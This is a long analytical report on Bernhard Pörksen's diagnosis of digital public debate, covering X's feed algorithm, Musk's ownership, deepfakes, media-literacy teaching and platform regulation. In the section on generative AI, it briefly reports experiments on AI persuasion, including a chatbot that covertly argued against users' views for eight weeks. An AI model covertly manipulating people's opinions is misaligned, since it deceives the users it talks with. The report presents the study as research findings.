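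For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more with the platform and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the criminal investigations into Trump. Their dislike of the other party did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the activists they had found through it.

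Pörksen is therefore right that hostile posts make people more hostile, though the change over ten days was small. The evidence that X's ranking itself adds much hostility is weaker. The later experiment did find that opinion shifted in one political direction, but this is more relevant to his warnings about X's owner than to his general theory of irritation. Neither experiment measured whether users came to believe anything false.

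### Musk and the ownership of public debate

In November 2024 Trump had just won his second election, and Elon Musk could expect a reward for supporting him. DW's *Elon Musk's grip on politics is stronger than ever* (2024) reported that analysts were warning of a threat to democracy from people who use technology to wield power. Pörksen gave an interview on the subject to the public broadcaster ZDF on 18 November. This report takes his remarks from Joachim von Gottberg's article in the youth-protection journal JMS-Report (2024), not from the interview itself.

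According to the article, Pörksen said that Musk was combining digital power over infrastructure with media power and political power. He thought this threatened the separation of powers, which depends on keeping different spheres apart. He said an "entrepreneur oligarchy" could emerge, and accused Musk of forcing engineers to prioritize his own posts. He also said that the public sphere must not become private property, but that no institution was strong enough to prevent this.

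Pörksen is stretching the term "separation of powers", which strictly refers to the division between parliament, government and courts. Nor was it new for a media owner to hold high office. Berlusconi owned private channels and, as prime minister, also had influence over the public broadcaster RAI. Musk has a different kind of power as the owner of X, because he can adjust how widely ordinary users' posts spread. Magalhães (2024) draws a similar distinction in *Musk Reinvented Platform Power. We Should Take Heed*, arguing that platforms had always moderated speech badly and often unjustly, but had not aimed to be systematically partisan. The 2023 feed experiment found a conservative tilt on X after Musk bought it, which is consistent with the suspicion of deliberate partisanship but doesn't prove that he ordered it.

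Musk's political alliance with President Trump did not last. In April 2025 the historian Jessica Gienow-Hecht discussed Musk's withdrawal from American politics on German radio. She considered it a significant loss for the AfD, which he had supported in the German election campaign, according to SCRIPTS's *Jessica Gienow-Hecht on Elon Musk's departure from the U.S. government* (2025). Two months later he was in open dispute with the president, and George Washington University's *Todd Belt spoke to ARD* (2025) calls him a "former advisor". This doesn't refute Pörksen, who had said only that an oligarchy could emerge. But it suggests that Musk's ownership of X is the more lasting problem, because he did not need a government post to keep the platform. In August 2025 Pörksen still complained in the bpb podcast that Musk had turned X into a "cesspool".

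### Generative AI and troll armies

*Die große Gereiztheit* appeared more than four years before ChatGPT, but its first chapter begins with a machine that passes for a human. In Alan Turing's test, a person exchanges messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a computer. Pörksen mentions Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that pretended to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and, according to the University of Reading, passed the test in 2014. Some critics say such a success is less about how intelligent machines are than about how badly people judge where a message comes from. Pörksen sees internet users in much the same position and calls the resulting mood "felt manipulation".

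Such a mood can do harm even when nobody believes a particular fake. In the Lisa case, several media outlets hinted that relatives who appeared in public might be actors. Nobody could verify this, but the hint added to the impression that the whole affair was staged. Similarly, people who constantly hear about deepfakes, the realistic fake images, recordings and videos that AI systems produce, may start to doubt genuine recordings too. Warnings about deepfakes can therefore increase the suspicion they are meant to reduce.

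Pörksen discussed generative AI in a podcast of the Munich media conference Medientage on 8 November 2024, which this report knows only through von Gottberg's quotations in JMS-Report. He distinguishes two encounters with AI. In the first, algorithms sorted people's feeds in the background. In the second, people use tools such as ChatGPT to make things themselves, which he calls a "democratisation" of media manipulation. He also names Iran, China, North Korea and Russia as states that push into Western networks with troll armies and deepfakes to undermine ideas of truth.

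The journal quotes Pörksen as warning of a new digital "federalism", but he almost certainly said "feudalism", the word he used in the bpb podcast. It also quotes him as saying that a single disinformation tweet by Musk drew 1.2 billion views, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had published that figure in August 2024 for about fifty misleading election posts by Musk combined. Von Gottberg adds the Romanian presidential election, which the constitutional court annulled on 6 December 2024 over suspected Russian manipulation through social media. The annulment came four weeks after the podcast, so the example is von Gottberg's, not Pörksen's. The judgment does not establish how many votes the campaign changed.

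Fakes have played a smaller part in elections than many people feared, at least up to 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases from that year's elections around the world and found no intention to deceive in half of them, for instance where a campaign used AI to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. This is good evidence that deepfakes did not decide those elections, but it is much less reassuring about 2026, because the tools have improved so quickly. Deutschlandfunk's *Im Krieg gegen die Lügen im Netz* (2026), a radio feature broadcast six days before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, describes false reports as politically explosive and says that AI fuels them further.

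AI may influence people more by arguing with them than by faking videos. Two experiments published in 2026 measured how persuasive it is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 participants, using a chatbot that covertly argued against a user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

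Both experiments measured persuasion, not the spread of falsehoods. These can occur separately, since a chatbot can persuade someone with true statements and a troll can spread a lie that convinces nobody. The results still bear on Pörksen's picture of a public that propaganda slowly wears down. In this case, hidden, occasional influence had very little effect, while open argument had a large one. An operator who wants to sway an election through such arguments first has to get voters into a proper conversation, which is harder than flooding their feeds with pictures.

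The media theorist Felix Stalder, a professor at the Zurich University of the Arts, focuses on the people behind such campaigns. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit*, Stalder (2026) argues that people use AI to shape public debate as they wish, and that AI itself is not taking over the public sphere. He says AI is not autonomous and will not become so. This prediction is stronger than his argument requires, because even a system that works for days without supervision can be serving a party or a government that gave it the task.

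Pörksen would agree with most of this, since he too blames troll armies and platform owners. But his language of information storms and fever attacks can make the damage sound as if nobody caused it. Stalder's question about who is using the technology, and for what, is more useful to a reporter investigating a particular fake, because the answer gives the reporter someone to ask for an explanation.

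### Stuck in puberty

In 2018 Pörksen described society as going through a "mental puberty" in its use of new media, with growing pains that the right education could ease. In the bpb podcast in August 2025, he hoped that the present was a "digital puberty" but admitted that it might be naive to expect it to end even within ten, twenty or thirty years, pointing to the rise of populism and the new power of disinformation.

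In October 2026, Pörksen said in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Medienforscher zieht im Interview düstere Bilanz* that "we are stuck" in puberty, and that society was helpless and overwhelmed in the face of disinformation and powerful technology companies. Puberty normally ends without anyone's help, so the metaphor no longer fits his diagnosis very well. He still believes people can learn to handle the media better, and thinks they should do so by learning to work like journalists.

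## Journalistic rules for everyone and the restoring of trust

In January 2015, from his window in Paris, Jordi Mir saw two masked men with guns. He filmed them for 42 seconds as they killed Ahmed Merabet, a policeman who lay on the ground begging for his life. The men had just murdered several people at the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, but Mir thought he was watching a bank robbery. He put the film on Facebook and deleted it 15 minutes later. By then others had copied it, and within the hour French television was showing the killing. Merabet's brother, who had recognised his voice, later asked the broadcasters how they dared to show the film.

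Pörksen tells this story at the start of *Die redaktionelle Gesellschaft* ("The Editorial Society"), an essay published by bpb (2023), though he wrongly dates the attack to 2014. He concludes that the people once known as the audience now share responsibility for public debate. In an editorial society, all citizens know and apply the basic rules of good journalism. Joachim Becker, the director of Hesse's media regulator, recalls in epd medien's *Netzgesellschaft* (2021) that the idea came from Australia and that Pörksen brought it into the German debate.

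Pörksen calls journalism "much more than a profession" because anyone with a phone now does some of an editor's work, choosing what to publish and whom to believe. In his 2022 essay, Pörksen lists five maxims that he thinks concern everybody:

- Check first, publish later.
- Analyse your sources.
- Hear the other side too.
- Be guided by relevance and proportion.
- Be sceptical.

Most of these rules would not have stopped Mir, because his film was genuine and he was its source. A sense of proportion might have held him back, but the list has no rule about the dignity of a dying man or the feelings of his family. The journalism scholar Horst Pöttker considers respect for the line between public and private life a mark of professional work, and it belongs on the list. The television editors presumably knew all these rules but still showed the film.

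The rule "Be sceptical" also needs a limit, because the tobacco industry wanted people to be sceptical. Neuberger's requirement that a doubt name a possible error would help set that limit.

### Forty minutes on TikTok

Pörksen's 2022 essay contains a claim that would be good for his pupils to check. He writes, without giving a source, that TikTok users encounter false reports and Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine on average 40 minutes after installing the app. The figure probably comes from a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Cadier, Labbé and colleagues (2022) described the test in *WarTok* six weeks before his essay appeared.

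Six NewsGuard analysts in Switzerland, Italy, Germany, Britain and the United States opened new TikTok accounts. They scrolled through the personalised feed for 45 minutes without searching or following anyone, and had instructions to watch every video about the war in full. Within 40 minutes, all six had seen false or misleading content about the war.

Forty minutes is therefore an upper limit, and "on average" is wrong. Within 29 minutes, one French-speaking analyst saw a video of Putin claiming that neo-Nazis had taken power in Ukraine. Even if the other five had all waited the full 40, the average would have been about 38 minutes, and it may have been much lower. Pörksen's version therefore understates how quickly this happened for these six people.

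The test does not show what TikTok users see on average. The analysts watched every war video to the end, and TikTok chooses new videos partly by what people watch. By the end of the test, their feeds contained almost nothing but the war. NewsGuard says it designed the test to mimic normal use, but TikTok replied that the test did "not mimic standard viewing behaviour", as reported in Euronews' *New TikTok users exposed to fake news about Russia-Ukraine war, study reveals* (2022). TikTok has an obvious interest in saying so, but it has a point, because someone who skips the war videos may see far fewer of them.

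The analysts also saw falsehoods that were not Russian, such as video game footage presented as a Ukrainian pilot shooting down six Russian jets. Cadier and colleagues do not report that every analyst saw Kremlin propaganda.

It would be accurate to say that six testers who watched every war video all encountered falsehoods within 40 minutes. That is still alarming for a platform full of teenagers. But the mistake appeared in an essay about checking facts, written by a trained journalist. Evidently, people who know the rules do not always apply them, especially when a figure supports what they already think.

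### Schools

In the same essay, Pörksen sees hope in a "grassroots revolution" of media education led by journalists. His main example is the association Journalismus macht Schule, whose name is a pun on journalism running a school and journalism catching on. The association reports that it has visited thousands of German schools since 2019. Its work has included media days for pupils and teachers, online workshops, podcasts, and seminars at universities and adult education centres. Newspapers, public broadcasters and foundations work together on it, and many of the journalists and teachers take part in their free time.

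These figures measure how many activities took place, not what pupils could do afterwards. A single visit from a well-known reporter may mainly give pupils a good impression of that reporter.

Beyond visits, Pörksen proposes a separate school subject that combines philosophical ethics, social psychology, media studies and computer science, in which pupils would analyse media power and also produce media themselves. He likewise makes the intelligent use of information part of general education in *Digital Fever*, the English edition of *Die große Gereiztheit*. He is impatient with governments that buy equipment instead. According to a second-hand account of his ZDF interview in November 2024, he mocked the belief that one can deal with a media revolution by dropping a few pallets of iPads over the nation's schools.

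Opponents of a separate subject reply that schools cannot solve every social problem and that media already come up in all subjects. But this approach leaves a great deal to individual teachers, many of whom need training themselves. At the conference documented by epd medien, the moderator Ingrid Scheithauer cited a survey of teachers who teach media literacy. Almost a third believed that journalists need a licence, and about as many thought that a ministry has to approve articles about its minister. A third thought that the government uses the Bundespressekonferenz to set the week's topics, but it is an association of journalists who invite politicians to answer their questions. If pupils pick up these beliefs at school, they learn a mild version of the "Lügenpresse" charge.

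Adults are harder to reach. The sociologist Anna-Katharina Meßmer said at the same conference that younger people use a wider range of media, which usually goes with greater competence. She wanted to bring training into workplaces. Pörksen agrees that schools are not enough and calls for a "great conversation" about standards of publishing. The idea is appealing, but such a conversation will mostly attract people who already care about the subject.

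### Does the teaching work?

Researchers usually measure success by "discernment", the average credibility rating people give true items minus the average they give false ones. Discernment can rise even when trust in true items falls. Suppose a woman rates true headlines at 3.0 and false ones at 2.0 on a four-point scale, and after a lesson rates them at 2.9 and 1.7. Her discernment has risen from 1.0 to 1.2, but she trusts accurate news less.

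Something similar happened in a 2020 trial by Guess and colleagues. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes the trial's design, in which some participants were randomly assigned to read ten tips from a Facebook campaign and others received none. The tips were close to Pörksen's maxims: examine the source and the evidence, and compare what other outlets report. In the United States, discernment between mainstream and false news rose by 26.5 per cent. The tips lowered the ratings of false headlines and, to a lesser extent, of mainstream news. Discernment rose by 17.5 per cent among highly educated internet users in India, but the tips had no effect in a largely rural Indian sample.

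A more recent trial, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), tested lessons on recognising AI-generated images. Participants who received a written lesson judged 68.8 per cent of deepfakes correctly, 7.5 percentage points more than the control group. Those who received a visual lesson judged 74.3 per cent correctly, a gain of 13 points. These gains are useful, but even the better group got about a quarter of the fakes wrong, and any lesson based on visible flaws will become less effective as image generators improve.

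The researchers also tested whether the lessons had made people more suspicious of real images. They treated a change of up to five points in either direction as too small to matter. The result was inconclusive, so the trial neither shows nor rules out that the lessons damaged trust in real images.

Skill is only part of the problem. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that taught participants to verify images with misleading captions and also tested incentives. The incentives improved discernment and verification. This suggests that some people could check a picture but don't bother without a reward, and Pörksen's maxims do not give them a reason to.

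People also cannot easily tell how good they are at this. Someone who distrusts every newspaper may well consider himself exceptionally media-literate. In *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026), scores on a media literacy test were a better predictor of who would recognise misinformation than people's opinions of their own skills.

The two trials with effect sizes tested brief lessons, so they are a poor guide to what a school subject taught over several years could achieve. They do support teaching people to check sources. But a course that mainly taught pupils to be sceptical could make the trust problem worse. Pupils also need practice in recognising when a report is good enough to believe.

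### Platforms

The second part of Pörksen's programme concerns the companies that distribute what everyone publishes. In 2022 he admitted that nobody had a tested model of regulation that would drastically reduce hate speech and false reports while protecting free expression. He proposes platform councils that would make public how companies moderate posts, deal with political advertising and disinformation, and influence opinion. Users could also turn to the councils to get decisions corrected.

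This is a sensible extension of his maxims, because people can hardly analyse their sources without knowing why a post appeared in their feed. But it would be difficult to enforce, since an owner who has made engineers promote his own posts, as Pörksen says Musk did, is unlikely to be embarrassed by a council's report.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted a few months after the 2022 essay, has more force. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create for public debate and to explain their moderation decisions, and the European Commission can fine them up to six per cent of their worldwide turnover. According to the second-hand account of the ZDF interview, Pörksen says the law goes in the right direction and the EU must not give in to Musk's threats.

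Pörksen wants the authorities to pursue calls for violence on Telegram faster and more harshly, but he does not favour banning everything he dislikes. In CJR's *In Germany, a ‘public media critic’ tackles Trump and ‘epistemological Switzerland’* (2024), he described the interior minister's 2024 ban on the far-right magazine *Compact* as rushed and badly executed. He said he detested the magazine's conspiracy theories, but that this did not mean one had to ban it. A court suspended the ban.

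Others who share his concern go further. At the conference in Frankfurt, the communication scholar Otfried Jarren called for public funding of new platforms as well as regulation of the old ones. Brosda (2024), a Social Democrat who is Hamburg's senator for culture and media, also uses the term "editorial society" and wants media literacy in the curriculum. He adds that society must not accept media power being concentrated in ever fewer hands. A council can reveal how an owner uses a platform, but only competition or limits on ownership would give people alternatives to it.

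### Newsrooms and their critics

Pörksen's third demand is that journalists change too. In the 2022 essay he concedes that some journalism is bad, citing herd behaviour, stupid clickbait and pointless scandal, but he gives this only one sentence. People can learn from standards that professionals often fail to meet, but a pupil whose visiting reporter works for a paper full of clickbait will want a longer answer.

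He also wants journalists to talk with their critics. In *Die Kunst des Miteinander-Redens* ("The Art of Talking with Each Other", 2020), he and the psychologist Friedemann Schulz von Thun recommend combining empathy with a willingness to argue about the facts. They use Schulz von Thun's "values square", in which every virtue needs a counterpart to stop it from becoming a vice. An editor answering an angry reader, for example, needs both empathy and confrontation, because empathy alone turns into flattery and confrontation alone into contempt. The book also discusses "red lines" beyond which conversation should stop. Journalists need such lines for professional deniers, who gain from the debate itself.

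In *Zuhören* ("Listening", 2025), Pörksen distinguishes two ways of listening. With the "I-ear" people ask whether they agree with what they hear, and with the "you-ear" they ask in what kind of world it would make sense to the speaker. Listening with the you-ear could help a reporter understand why a subscriber feels ignored without accepting her account of the facts.

In 2024 the editor-in-chief of *Der Spiegel* asked Pörksen to assess the magazine's reporting in its own pages. According to CJR, he had access to its archives and staff, received no pay, and the magazine promised to print his verdicts unedited. The magazine first suggested that he examine its pandemic coverage, but he had trouble finding factual errors, so he turned to what he calls the "grammar" and "rhetorical routines" of journalism. His first essay criticised, among other things, photographs that made Trump look virile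 and triumphant.

This is brave of the magazine and probably useful to its editors, but it does little for a reader who has found a mistake in an issue. Pöttker's (2017) remedies are more practical. In a set of theses on the "Lügenpresse" charge, he argues that people who report under time pressure will inevitably make errors and should deal with them openly. He recommends regular correction columns, and ombudsmen in each town or region who know the area, decide on complaints quickly and publish their reasons in the paper concerned. Readers would learn how journalists work from cases they care about.

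Pöttker also wants the state to help pay for journalists' training. The German constitution rules out compulsory training, but he sees no obstacle to offering it, and thinks regulated admission could bring more people from immigrant families into the profession. Pörksen's programme has no real equivalent, although Pöttker's proposal would address the complaint that journalists all come from the same milieu.

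The conservative think tank Denkfabrik R21 (2026) agrees with Pöttker about openness and says that only an active culture of admitting errors and as much transparency as possible can restore lost trust. It also wants journalists to inform broadly instead of lecturing. Pörksen demands media education with "normative decisiveness", so he would have to make sure his lessons do not sound like the lecturing that already annoys these critics.

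Corrections and conversations take time, and newsrooms have less and less of it. In *Nachrichtenjournalismus in der Vertrauenskrise*, the communication scholar Lutz Hagen (2015) connects distrust with this shortage. He finds no evidence that German media lie across the board, but thinks that a real decline in quality explains part of the criticism. American newspapers lost almost 60 per cent of their advertising revenue after 2003 and cut more than a third of their editorial staff, while competition from online media rewarded speed over care.

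Hagen's economic argument gives Pörksen some unexpected support. Readers know what a newspaper costs but often cannot judge whether its reports are true. In such a market, cheap, poor products tend to drive out good ones, because buyers don't know what they would be paying extra for. If schools taught people to recognise careful reporting, more of them might be willing to pay for it. Pöttker hopes for much the same, though he wants journalists to do the explaining.

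### Who has to do the work?

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2020), a foundation close to the German Greens, warns against reducing media policy to well-meant media literacy initiatives. Given the power of the platforms, it calls for up-to-date national and European rules. The worry is that the editorial society makes every citizen responsible for fixing a problem that a few companies profit from.

Hagen's account of news as a public good shows how heavy this burden is. A well-informed electorate benefits everyone, but one voter's contribution is too small to notice, and she enjoys the benefit even if she never checks a source. She therefore gains little personally from spending an evening verifying reports for the good of democracy. Teaching her how to do it makes this a little easier, but her incentive remains weak.

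Pörksen anticipates the objection in the bpb essay, where he rejects an "ethics of sharing" that addresses only the individual who posts, calling it the wrong answer to the right question. He also criticises a vague, politically hollow idea of media competence. For him, education also has to involve journalists and the people who direct the flow of information on social networks. The Mir case supports his view, because one man's mistake became a worldwide event only through Facebook and the television stations.

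The philosopher Cristina Lafont, writing in the same issue, doubts that even this is enough. She agrees that moderating public debate should not be left to private companies, but points out that state control risks censorship and that courts could not handle the volume of posts. Her deeper objection is that people also separate into like-minded groups offline, by choosing where to live and which channels to watch, and that growing inequality may be driving them apart. If so, better platforms and better-educated users will not bring them back together.

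Lafont proposes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue and publish the main arguments for and against a policy. They would throw out manipulative claims and do much of the tedious sorting for everyone else. This deals with the burden more directly than Pörksen's plan does, because the checking would be done by a few hundred people who have time and good information. The rest of the public would still have to trust them, and journalists would have to report what they found.

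Pörksen's answer is right in principle, but his programme is lopsided. Citizens get five clear rules they can follow today, while the duties of platforms depend on councils that do not yet exist and on a law that others must enforce. He ends the 2022 essay by asking what remains except to trust in the maturity of the individual. He invites his readers to spend Press Freedom Day discussing propaganda with a few people, but sets no task for publishers or platforms.
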